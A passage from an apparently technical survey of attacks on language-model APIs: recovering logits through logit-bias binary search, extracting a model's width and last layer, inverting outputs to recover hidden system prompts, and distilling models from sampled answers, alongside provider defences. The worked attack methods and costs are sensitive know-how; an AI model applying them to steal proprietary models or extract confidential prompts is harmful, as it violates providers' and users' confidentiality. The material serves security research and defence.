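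Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts of open models adopt a common sampler and let customers set the seed, so that anyone with the weights can check the output. For a private model, the same arrangement would let customers know the sampling noise, which they need to narrow down the model's logits. A provider could prevent this by deriving the noise from a secret key, but customers without the key could then no longer replay the sampling to check it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a key in a scheme where the provider picks the seeds to defend against distillation.

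## Recovering logits with token biases alone

A user who knows the sampling noise can choose a seed that brings two tokens close to a tie, then use the winner to tightly bound the gap between their logits. Users can create the same near-tie without knowing the noise by adding a chosen bias to one token's logit.

This helps even someone who only counts. If the user adds $b$ to the logit of token $i$ and samples at temperature 1, then

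$$z_i - z_j \approx \ln\frac{c_i}{c_j} - b$$

The standard error is still $\sqrt{1/c_i + 1/c_j}$, because subtracting the known bias adds no error. Undoing a high temperature, by contrast, multiplies the error by T. In the soup model, a bias of 5 on "loud" makes it as common as "hot", and estimating their gap to within 0.1 takes about 480 draws instead of 21,000. A bias also raises the probability of one token without raising the others in the tail. In the earlier example with 100,000 tail tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, measuring one of them took 23 million draws at the best temperature. With a bias of 13.7 on that token, it takes about 420.

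### Searching for one logit

At temperature 0, the user doesn't need to count repeated samples. The API returns the token with the highest sum of logit and bias, so one reply shows whether the bias was large enough to close the gap between two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues use this in a binary search that halves the possible range with each query. For example, suppose the gap between "hot" and "loud" is 5, but the user knows only that it is below 100, the largest bias OpenAI accepts.

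| Query | Bias on "loud" | Token returned | The gap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | loud | 0 and 50 |
| 2 | 25 | loud | 0 and 25 |
| 3 | 12.5 | loud | 0 and 12.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | loud | 0 and 6.25 |
| 5 | 3.125 | hot | 3.125 and 6.25 |
| 6 | 4.688 | hot | 4.688 and 6.25 |
| 7 | 5.469 | loud | 4.688 and 5.469 |
| 8 | 5.078 | loud | 4.688 and 5.078 |
| 9 | 4.883 | hot | 4.883 and 5.078 |
| 10 | 4.980 | hot | 4.980 and 5.078 |

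Ten queries confine the gap to an interval less than 0.1 wide. If the gap can be as large as B and the user wants it to within ε, the search takes about

$$\log_2\frac{B}{\varepsilon}$$

queries. The token's rarity doesn't enter the formula. Ten queries would measure the one-in-nine-million runner-up from OpenAI's headline test as well as they measure "loud". Extra precision is also cheap. Making the error ten times smaller takes three or four more queries, while counting takes a hundred times as many draws, even with the best bias.

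The search gives gaps between logits, and turning gaps into probabilities requires the softmax denominator, which sums over the whole vocabulary. An API that returns the log-probability of the top token removes this difficulty. If β is the smallest bias that makes token $i$ win, then

$$\ln p_i = \ln p_{\text{top}} - \beta$$

For "loud" this gives −0.354 − 5 = −5.354, as in the report's first table. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes this search as possible on OpenAI's API and uses the recovered distributions to infer hidden prompts.

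When no log-probabilities are available, the user can find the leading tokens in order by banning each top token in turn with a bias of −100, and then measure the gaps between their logits. Doing this for twenty tokens would take about 210 queries. Ignoring all other tokens causes the same error as truncation.

A wrong reply does more harm in a binary search than in counting, because it can discard the half of the range that holds the answer. Chen and Gong measured the effect on a related search that needs about 48 replies, reversing each reply at random with a probability of 10%. Asking each question once and accepting the reply gave the exact result in 17 of 2,520 runs. Asking each question nine times and following the majority raised that to 2,411 runs, with 437 replies per run. Repeating each question only until the evidence was strong enough gave the exact result in 2,502 runs, with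 an average of 243 replies. Server noise should do less harm than these random reversals, because it mostly changes replies when two totals are nearly equal, and a mistake then reduces precision only slightly.

### From one logit to the last layer

At ten queries per token, recovering a complete logit vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes a million queries, which few users would find worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues wanted thousands of these vectors because they all lie in the same $h$-dimensional space, where $h$ is the network's width, so together they reveal $h$ and the network's final matrix, $W$.

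The attack collects vectors for somewhat more than $h$ random prompts and computes their singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction. The first $h$ are large and the rest are zero apart from rounding error. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop to near zero came within one place of 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, it came at 757 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

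The same calculation gives $W$ multiplied by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. No queries can determine $W$ exactly, because a model with a rotated $W$ and correspondingly rotated earlier layers returns identical outputs.

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned the top five log-probabilities after applying the bias, which made complete vectors fairly cheap. A large bias B pushes a chosen token into the top five, and its gap from the ordinary top token R is then

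$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where $y$ stands for the returned log-probabilities. Four chosen tokens can share a query with R, so each logit costs a quarter of a query.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048), for $1 and $2, and their last layers for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. They did not extract the last layers of the GPT-3.5 models, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

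Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). The singular values they computed for GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider.

### Many tokens in one query

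Without scores, a query that biases a single token wastes most of what the reply could reveal. Suppose the user adds 2 to "salty", 2 to "cold" and 4 to "loud". The totals for "hot", "salty", "cold" and "loud" are then 5, 6, 4 and 4, and the API returns "salty". That reply proves that "hot" leads "salty" by at most 2, that "cold" is not ahead of "salty", and that "salty" leads "loud" by at least 2. In general, if token $k$ wins, then for every other token $j$

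$$z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j$$

OpenAI accepted biases on up to 300 tokens, so one query could yield about 300 of these inequalities.

The inequalities also combine. If A leads B by at most 2 and B leads C by at most 3, then A leads C by at most 5. Finding the tightest such bound for every token is a shortest-path problem, which Carlini and colleagues solve with a standard algorithm after each query.

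The choice of biases matters too. Setting each bias by the middle of the token's remaining range seems natural, but tokens with wide ranges then win nearly every time, and tokens with narrow ranges seldom appear in the replies. The better version places a threshold a fraction $c$ of the way up each range and sets the biases so that a token beats the top token only if its logit lies above the threshold. With N biased tokens and

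$$c^N = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

the top token wins about as often as an average rival, if every value in a range is equally likely. For 300 tokens, $c$ is 0.981.

The table gives the measured cost of each method. The last column applies it to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Method | Scores returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens compared with the top token | top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
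| Five tokens, solved as equations | top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 | 64,000 |
| One token, bias of −1 | top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Binary search, one token | none | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | none | 15.7 | 5.4 | 540,000 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | none | 18.0 | 3.7 | 370,000 |

When log-probabilities are withheld, the best attack needs about fifteen times as many queries and is slightly less precise. Carlini and colleagues put the increase at a factor of ten.

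Some of the methods that use scores also perform worse in practice than in theory. Solving for five tokens at once should take 0.2 queries per logit, but the equations subtract nearly equal numbers, which loses most of the significant digits, so the attacker has to repeat queries. The method with a bias of −1 lowers a token's probability slightly and measures how much the top token's log-probability rises. Biasing "loud" raises the log-probability of "hot" by only 0.003. For a token with one chance in a million, the rise is less than a millionth, which server noise can easily hide.

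Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting enough vectors to determine the output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $512 with a stable method that uses five scores per query. At the same price per query, the best text-only method would need 1.5 billion queries and cost about $7,600. (Their own figure for a text-only search of one token at a time is $16,384, but it appears to use a base-10 logarithm. With base 2, it comes to about $54,000.) A competitor could easily pay $7,600, so the number of queries might be the bigger obstacle. At 100 per second, they would take almost six months, even if rate limits allowed them. Finding only the width requires measuring slightly more than $h$ tokens per prompt instead of the whole vocabulary, which reduces the total to about 62 million queries.

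### What rounding adds

The attacks on OpenAI's models all used scores. Chen and Gong extracted a complete last layer from text alone, but their model was tiny, with 260,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 512 tokens. They searched for each logit separately to nearly full precision, which took about 27 replies per logit and 14,000 per prompt. Each of their three runs used 96 or 192 prompts and found the correct width, 64. The recovered matrices were accurate to a few parts in a million, up to a change of coordinates.

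They also recovered the constant that all the logits share, which the other methods can't do. In exact arithmetic, no bias query can reveal this constant because it cancels out of every comparison. Rounding makes it detectable, because computers round larger numbers more coarsely. In the common 32-bit format, for example, the spacing between representable numbers doubles at 32.

Two tokens with logits 30 and 28 have the same probabilities as two tokens with logits 29.875 and 27.875. Suppose we add 2 to the first logit in each pair and slightly more than 4 to the second. In the first pair, both totals round to exactly 32, so the sampler's tie-breaking rule can favour the first token. In the second pair, the totals are just below 32, where floating-point numbers are spaced finely enough to preserve the difference, so the sampler picks the second token.

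If the user knows roughly where the logits lie, at most 52 queries recover two tokens' logits exactly, including the two queries that select the tokens. On three popular open-source engines running a small Qwen model, a broader search succeeded in all 384 tests, using about 119 queries per test. Chen and Gong did not test a commercial API. The constant shared by all logits has limited value because it doesn't affect any probability, but it does supply the one component of the last layer that differences between logits leave out. A provider can close this leak by subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases, which did not change the winning token in any of 9,216 tests with random biases.

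### How much one reply can carry

Carlini and colleagues also work out how far a better text-only attack could reduce the cost. Suppose each of $l$ logits could lie anywhere in a range of width B, and the user wants each to within ε. Each logit then has about B/ε distinguishable values, which takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ bits to specify. A reply names one of $l$ tokens, so it carries at most $\log_2 l$ bits. The number of queries is therefore at least

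$$\frac{l\,\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 l}$$

If the user can bias only 300 tokens at a time, $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2, replaces $\log_2 l$ in the denominator. For B = 100 and an error of $2^{-18}$, the minimum is then about 3.0 queries per logit, so the measured 3.7 leaves little room for improvement. A search that biases one token needs many more queries because each query has only two possible replies and so yields at most one bit.

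By the same accounting, a query with chosen biases reveals more about the logits than a random sample does. At temperature 0, the logits and biases fully determine the reply, so whatever the user couldn't predict about it is information about the logits. The user can also choose biases that make many replies seem about equally likely in advance, so that the actual reply reveals more.

A random draw from a peaked distribution gives little information about the token probabilities. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the reply carries at most 0.08 bits, because it is nearly always the same. Most of that information reflects the sampler's randomness, which would remain even if the user knew both probabilities exactly. Estimating the 1% probability to within 10% of its value takes 9,900 draws, while ten bias queries give the gap between the two logits with similar accuracy.

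The lower bound assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Real logits cluster, so an attacker with good initial guesses could use fewer queries. They also depend on one another through the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues show that once someone has determined the output space, $h$ well-chosen logits fix all the others. At a width of 4,096, each new prompt then takes about 15,000 text-only queries instead of 370,000. Determining the output space takes many more queries, but it has to be done only once, and whoever does it can publish the result. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues put the requirement at around 4,600 log-probabilities per position instead of 100,277.

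### What the providers changed

After the disclosure, OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* dated the change to 3 March 2024 and noticed that the bias still affected which token the model chose. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reports the same change. Google also changed its API, but Carlini and colleagues say only that its measures prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

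OpenAI's change stops users from biasing a chosen token to reveal its log-probability, but the binary search still works because it needs only the winning token. The top token's log-probability even helps the search, since it lets a user convert each logit gap into a probability. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was relying on the remaining attack being inefficient.

Carlini and colleagues list this kind of restriction, which allows biases or scores but not both in one request, among the milder defences. The simplest strong defence is to remove the bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, but customers would lose a useful control. For example, in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned a single set of biases for the whole vocabulary and added it at every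 step of an answer, which improved models' results on mathematics and reasoning tests without access to their weights.

A provider could replace the bias with a block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not adjust their logits. This would stop the search, because banning the top token repeatedly reveals the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their logits. A block-list would still help someone who estimates probabilities by counting samples at temperature 1. With "hot" and "salty" banned, "cold" and "loud" appear 88% and 12% of the time, and about 950 draws are enough to estimate the gap between their logits to within 0.1, compared with 24,000 without the ban. Banning a few hundred tokens would help much less in a long, flat tail.

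Other defences protect the last layer more than the logits. A provider can add small random components to the final layer to make the model look wider than it is. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The provider could also add noise to the logits, which would reduce quality somewhat, or train a model whose last layers don't confine the outputs to a low-dimensional space. Training such a model would prevent an attacker from inferring 100,000 logits from 4,096 of them, but the attacker could still find each logit separately by binary search.

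OpenAI's help page still describes the logit bias, and a user in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?* applied it to GPT-4o mini, whose returned log-probabilities ignore it. It is less clear whether the newest models accept it. Many reasoning models also don't support temperature 0, and without it the user has to go back to counting sampled outputs, though the bias still helps. Hidden reasoning that varies between requests makes the search harder still. Since Anthropic and Google don't document a logit bias, the search is most practical on older OpenAI models and on private models that companies serve through open-source engines with the setting left on.

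### Structure shared between prompts

The last layer limits the logits at a single position. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a similar limit across whole continuations. They built a matrix with one row per prompt. Each column pairs a possible continuation with a next token, and each entry is that token's logit after the prompt and the continuation. For many models, this matrix has low approximate rank, so a modest number of rows can be combined to approximate the rest. The researchers could generate a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts.

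Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, prove that this structure makes a model learnable. Their algorithm produces a copy close to the original in total variation distance. The number of queries grows polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length, although the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. A simplified version, run on a model with 8 million parameters, learned to write readable but odd children's stories.

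The proof makes two strong assumptions. The first is that each query returns the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, which no major commercial API does. The second is that the error of the low-rank approximation falls like $1/d^C$, where $d$ is the rank and $C$ is a large constant. On a model with a billion parameters, the measured error fell like $1/d^{0.1}$, approximately. At that rate, halving the error requires about a thousand times the rank.

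*Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) studies a setting closer to that of a user who sees only text. Each query supplies a prefix and returns one random continuation, with no scores and no biases. Liu and Moitra prove that polynomially many such queries are enough to learn any low-rank distribution. Their algorithm finds a small set of prefixes whose continuation probabilities can be combined to give those of every other prefix. Errors in these combinations would normally multiply with each new token, so the algorithm replaces its estimate at every step with the closest valid distribution in KL divergence.

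Being able to choose the prefix is essential because some distributions of very low rank encode problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve from ordinary random samples, however many it has.

Liu and Moitra assume a fixed text length and low rank in the probabilities, but the evidence from real models is for low rank in the logits. Taking logarithms can change the rank completely, so their theorem doesn't show that anyone can copy a commercial model by sampling. Token biases offer another route in principle, because a search supplies approximate logits and Golowich and colleagues' algorithm allows for small errors in its inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each query in their theorem would then require about 370,000 API queries.

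## Recovering hidden prompts: random draws against directed search

Logits recovered by a bias search also carry information about the text that came before them. This matters to companies whose products place a hidden text, the system prompt, before every user's message. Language model inversion is the task of recovering such a text from the model's output. A user can't get the product's token distribution just by downloading an open-weight model, because the distribution depends on the hidden prompt.

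### What one distribution reveals

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first tested how long a word continues to affect a model's predictions. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared Llama-2 7B's next-token distributions before and after the change. The KL divergence fell towards zero further along in the text, but the stored probabilities still differed. Much of the remaining difference was in rare tokens, which contribute little to KL divergence because it weights each token by its probability.

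To turn such traces back into text, they trained an inverter based on T5, an older language model that converts one text into another. Llama-2's distribution is a list of 32,000 log-probabilities. The inverter cuts this list into 42 pieces, converts each into the kind of vector T5 normally receives for a word, and generates a guess at the prompt. They trained it on 2.3 million prompts, each paired with the distribution that followed it.

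On Llama-2 7B, the inverter recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly. Its average BLEU score, which measures the overlap of words and short phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59. For the chat version of the model, the results were 23% and 58. A second inverter, trained on sampled answers instead of probabilities, recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of 26. (The figures for the chat version come from a variant optimised for that model, according to Nazir and colleagues, who give 17% and 52 for the standard one.)

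The inverter recovered some parts of a prompt much better than others. In a test with personal details, it got 76% to 87% of country names right but fewer than 2% of surnames. It also turned a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into the same question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

These results are from 2023, and the inverter had only 222 million parameters. In a reduced version of the experiment, increasing the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8, so a modern inverter would probably recover more of the prompt.

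### Why random draws do badly

In the same reduced setting, Morris and colleagues retrained the inverter on only the most likely tokens.

| Most likely tokens kept | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 |
| all 32,000 | 38.5 |

The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, yet an inverter that gets only those loses almost half its BLEU score. Each rare token gives the inverter less information than a common one, but the rare tokens matter together because there are so many of them.

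That is the worst case for counting, because the other 31,000 tokens share 2% of the probability, an average of about 1 in 1.5 million each. Estimating the probability of one such token to within 10% takes about 155 million draws. A binary search at ten queries per token covers the whole vocabulary in 320,000 queries. In the same number of random draws, an average tail token would appear 0.2 times, so most of the counts would be zero.

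Morris and colleagues compared the two approaches. They simulated an API that accepts a logit bias and returns only the top token, recovered the distribution by search, and gave the result to the inverter. They also gave it frequencies from random draws. The search produced useful estimates in fewer queries. They attributed this to the information in very unlikely words, which random sampling almost never returns.

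Recovering a prompt this way takes many queries even with the search, and training the inverter would take far more. Collecting 2.3 million training distributions through an API, at 320,000 queries each, would take about 750 billion queries. Morris and colleagues avoided this because Llama-2 is an open model. Someone attacking a private model would have to train the inverter on an open one and hope that it transfers. When Morris and colleagues applied the inverter for the 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 13-billion-parameter version, a token-overlap score fell from 76 to 44.

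### Temperature, truncation and a "foolproof" defence

Morris and colleagues also tested whether a provider could protect prompts by changing its sampling settings. Recovery was best at temperature 1 and got worse at higher or lower temperatures. These results probably overstate the protection. Someone who has the exact distribution and knows the temperature can undo the temperature's effect, and the inverter did worse at other temperatures at least partly because all its training data came from temperature 1.

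Recovery was poor with both top-k and top-p truncation unless the sampler kept almost the whole distribution. Judging by the table, a threshold that removes only 2% of the probability can discard most of the information the inverter uses.

They concluded that the only foolproof defence is to return text without log-probabilities and set the temperature to 0, because with sampling switched on, enough draws reveal the distribution. Counting draws does fail at temperature 0.

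But the paper's search still works at that setting if the API accepts a logit bias. Earlier, the paper suggests random sampling as a defence against this search. The two pieces of advice conflict unless the provider also removes the logit bias. The conclusion also covers only one token position, while an ordinary answer has hundreds.

### More positions, fewer scores

Since a limited set of logits determines all the others, Nazir and colleagues could compress each distribution and give their inverter many positions of an answer instead of one. The inverter recovered 24% of Llama-2 Chat prompts exactly from one position, about the same as the earlier method, and 51% from 64 positions.

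Later positions help because an answer takes up different parts of the prompt as it proceeds. In one example, the word "afraid" could be recovered only after the model had produced the related word "fear". On code prompts, which were not in the training data, an inverter trained on 16 positions exactly recovered 23% of prompts when given 16 positions and 57% when given 32. The best version reached 60%.

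Nazir and colleagues generated all the answers at temperature 0. Their compressed representation consists of differences between log-probabilities, which a bias search can measure from text alone. Their method therefore works in principle in the setting that Morris and colleagues considered safe, as long as the API accepts a logit bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, however, 64 positions would require about 294,000 scores, or about 3 million queries at ten per score. The user would also need to supply the opening words of the answer, because a bias applies at every position and could change the earlier tokens. Nazir and colleagues acknowledge that removing the logit bias blocks their attack.

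Some APIs return only the top 20 log-probabilities at every position, leaving out nearly all of the tail. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, measured how far extra positions make up for missing scores. They assumed access to the model's weights, so they didn't need to train an inverter. Their algorithm adjusts a candidate prompt step by step until the model's output matches the target. The table shows how often it exactly recovered inputs of one to three random tokens on a model with 33 million parameters.

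| Logits known at each position | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, text at temperature 0 | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| top 5 | 19.5% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| top 25 | 54.7% | 94.9% | 91.6% |
| all 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

With ten output tokens and only the top 20 scores at each position, the result would fall between 86% and 95%, close to the result with every logit. A provider that returns those scores therefore reveals much more about a short prompt than the earlier BLEU table suggests, because that table covered one position and an inverter that couldn't check its guesses against the model.

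The first row shows results for the "foolproof" defence. The algorithm recovered one input in six from 100 tokens of text generated at temperature 0, but these inputs were extremely short. For inputs of up to ten tokens, it recovered 3.6% from 25 tokens of text, compared with 79.5% from the complete logits at a single position. Skapars and colleagues conclude that hiding the logits is an effective but incomplete defence.

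### Using ordinary answers

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used no probabilities. Their method, output2prompt, collects 64 ordinary answers to the same hidden prompt, each up to 64 tokens long for the chat model, and trains a T5 inverter on the text. The table compares it with the other trained inverters on prompts from the same collection.

| Inverter | Input | Llama-2 Chat: BLEU | Llama-2 Chat: exact | Llama-2: BLEU | Llama-2: exact |
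|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, text version | a sampled answer | 26 | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Morris and colleagues | one full distribution | 58 | 23% | 59 | 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 sampled answers | 57 | 21% | 68 | 41% |
| Nazir and colleagues | scores at 64 positions (32 for Llama-2) | 79 | 51% | 79 | 51% |

On the chat model, 64 answers were about as useful as one complete distribution. On the base model, they were more useful than the distribution, probably because base models tend to repeat their prompts. Collecting 64 answers takes 64 queries, while recovering the distribution by bias search takes about 320,000.

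Output2prompt infers the hidden prompt from the subject and wording of 64 answers, without estimating any probabilities. Those answers contain about 4,000 tokens from thousands of different distributions. Nearly all are likely tokens, but the method doesn't need the tail. Withholding log-probabilities is a strong defence against someone who needs the tail of one distribution and has no logit bias, but a much weaker one against someone who can achieve the same aim with many ordinary answers.

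Training is cheaper too. Zhang and colleagues used 1.9 million answers to 30,000 prompts, which would cost about $200 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 price. Output2prompt also transfers better between models. When trained on Llama-2 Chat, it recovered 9% of prompts exactly from GPT-3.5's answers. Nazir and colleagues' own inverter lost its advantage on a Mistral model, where its token-overlap score was 38, compared with 61 for output2prompt. They suggest that using log-probabilities makes an inverter more likely to rely on quirks of the model it was trained on.

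Collecting more answers eventually adds little. Increasing the number from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7. Making the answers more varied helps more. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased BLEU from 45 to 57 because the answers repeated each other less.

At temperature 0, 64 identical requests would return the same answer 64 times, but this doesn't protect a system prompt well because users can ask different questions and get a different answer to each. A single answer can also be informative at low temperatures. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained an encoder to convert an answer into vectors from which the original model, with its weights unchanged, generates the prompt. This method requires access to the weights. Raising the temperature was a weak defence against it, and lowering the temperature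 didn't help. With one answer per prompt, BLEU was 35.4 at temperature 0.5, 34.8 at 1 and 30.1 at 2. Exact recovery was about 7% at the two lower temperatures and just under 5% at the highest.

A newer method also uses a single answer but doesn't need the weights. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict text backwards, so that it starts from an answer and generates the prompt that came before it. They trained it on text from the target model, which generated a passage starting from each token in its vocabulary. They then fine-tuned the backward model on 400 real prompts. On 100 test prompts, they report exact-match scores of 65% for a small Qwen chat model and 17% for Llama-2 7B Chat.

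At least one of the measures behind those scores must differ from its usual definition. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token-overlap score of 100, so the average overlap can't be lower than the percentage of exact matches, but Suhail and colleagues report average overlaps of 64 for Qwen and 12 for Llama-2. The 65% may therefore not be the share of whole prompts recovered. On the same exact-match measure, the best version of output2prompt scored 25% for Qwen, although its guesses were slightly closer in meaning to the originals.

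Recovery is often much worse on prompts unlike the training data, although the code prompts in Nazir and colleagues' tests were an exception. Without further training, output2prompt had a BLEU score of only 2.5 on prompts that people had shared from ChatGPT. On 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, it scored 6.4, although GPT-4o judged about two-thirds of the recovered prompts likely to produce similar outputs. Nazir and colleagues' method, which uses log-probabilities, also scored only 7.7 and 10.8 on two sets of system prompts before fine-tuning. Recovering the meaning may be enough to imitate a product, but finding a password or an exact rule requires the original wording.

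Ordinary answers also can't reveal an instruction that never affects them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian, but to become a technology forecaster if the user types "CHANGE". Without that keyword, output2prompt would recover only the historian instruction. The second instruction might still change the probabilities of unlikely tokens, as the replaced synonyms did, but detecting it would require measuring those probabilities.

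## Copying a skill without recovering the probabilities

Like the recovery of hidden prompts, distillation can work from ordinary answers alone. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses as the standard method when the teacher returns only text. This trains the student to predict each next token, using one draw from each of perhaps millions of next-token distributions. One draw reveals very little about its distribution, but distillation doesn't require an accurate estimate of any single distribution.

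### One draw at each position

Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution at some position and $q$ the student's. If the teacher's sampled token is $x$, the student's log-loss is $-\ln q(x)$. Averaged over the teacher's possible draws, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\ln q(x)] = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The middle expression is the cross-entropy, which is the loss for a student trained on the teacher's full distribution. The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the student. Training on sampled tokens and training on full distributions therefore have the same optimum, $q = p$.

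Suppose the teacher answers "yes" with probability 70% and "no" with 30%, and the student currently gives each 50%. Each training step moves the student's logit for "yes" in proportion to the target minus the student's probability. If the student trains on the full distribution, the target is 0.7 and the difference is +0.2. If it trains on sampled tokens, the target is 1 or 0, so the difference is +0.5 in 70% of draws and −0.5 in the rest. This still averages +0.2, and the average falls to zero when the student reaches 70%. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.46 for a single draw and 0.046 for the average of 100 draws.

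Those 100 draws can come from 100 different texts. A language model uses the same parameters at every position, so what it learns from one question changes its predictions for similar ones. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes each next token in the teacher's text as a sample from the distribution the student should learn at that point. The teacher's full probabilities can replace that sample if they are available.

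Full distributions reduce the noise in training but don't eliminate it. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) traces the reduction to the law of total variance, which for a context $c$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{loss}) = \operatorname{Var}_c\big[H(p_c,q_c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_{x\sim p_c}(-\ln q_c(x))\big]$$

The variance comes partly from differences between contexts and partly from the random choice of token within each context. Full distributions remove only the variance within contexts. Taking $m$ draws at each position divides that variance by $m$, while using more positions reduces both kinds. Spreading the draws over new positions therefore works best, as in the provenance test, and ordinary answers do this automatically.

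The noise within a context matters most where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) sorted web text by the entropy of a model's predictions and trained small GPT-2 students on each part. Students that learned from a teacher's probabilities reached a given loss in fewer steps than students trained on the text alone, and the reduction was largest in the high-entropy parts. The teacher did not generate the text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about sampled answers.

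The identity requires independent draws, and the anti-distillation sampler by Diao and colleagues is designed to break that independence. The student also learns whatever distribution the API samples from. At temperature 0.5, the yes-or-no draws would train it towards 84.5% instead of 70%, and at temperature 0 towards 100%, though these shifts may not matter to a competitor who wants correct answers.

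### What the noise costs in theory

This argument depends heavily on shared parameters. Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, study a student without them, which learns a separate distribution over $A$ possible outputs for each of $S$ inputs. They prove how fast the student's total variation distance from the teacher can shrink, in the worst case, as the number of samples $n$ grows. The last column of the table applies their rates to a vocabulary of 100,000 and a distance of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

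| What the teacher returns | Error after n samples | Samples per input |
|---|---|---|
| the sampled token | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ | 40 million |
| the token and its probability | $SA/n$ | 2 million |
| the token and the full distribution | $S/n$ | 20 |

Such a student needs far more samples when scores are withheld. It needs fewer if the teacher is nearly certain at every input, because Zhao and Zhu show that the error from sampled tokens alone can then also shrink in proportion to $1/n$. A language model is nearly certain at many positions, and a student that generalises between contexts needs even fewer samples.

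A developer who receives each sampled token's probability can easily misuse it by weighting the token's loss by that probability. Likely tokens then count twice, once because they appear often and again because of the weight. Zhao and Zhu prove that the student converges to probabilities proportional to $p^2$. In the yes-or-no example, that gives 84.5%, the same as sampling at temperature 0.5. More data doesn't correct the error, but a loss based on squared differences between log-probabilities does.

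### What the top scores leave open

Some APIs return more than text but less than a full distribution. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculate how much the top K scores leave undetermined. They begin with an API that returns the K highest logits up to an unknown shared constant. The user then knows the ratios between the visible tokens' probabilities, and knows that no hidden token has a logit above the lowest visible one, τ. Many distributions satisfy these conditions. The largest total variation distance between any two of them is

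$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $Z_A$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the visible tokens.

One of the two distributions at this distance gives the hidden tokens no probability, and the other makes every hidden token as likely as the least likely visible one. No compatible pair can be further apart, because the distance between two distributions that give the hidden tokens total probabilities $s$ and $t$ is at most the larger of $s$ and $t$, and neither can exceed $U_K$.

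Suppose the API for the soup model returns only the logits of "hot" and "salty", which are 5 and 4. "Cold" and "loud" could each have a logit as high as 4, so $U_2$ is 0.35, although their true total probability is only 4%. If the API returns normalised log-probabilities instead, the user can add up the visible probabilities and work out that "cold" and "loud" total exactly 4%. The user still doesn't know how that 4% is split between them, but the largest possible distance falls to 0.04.

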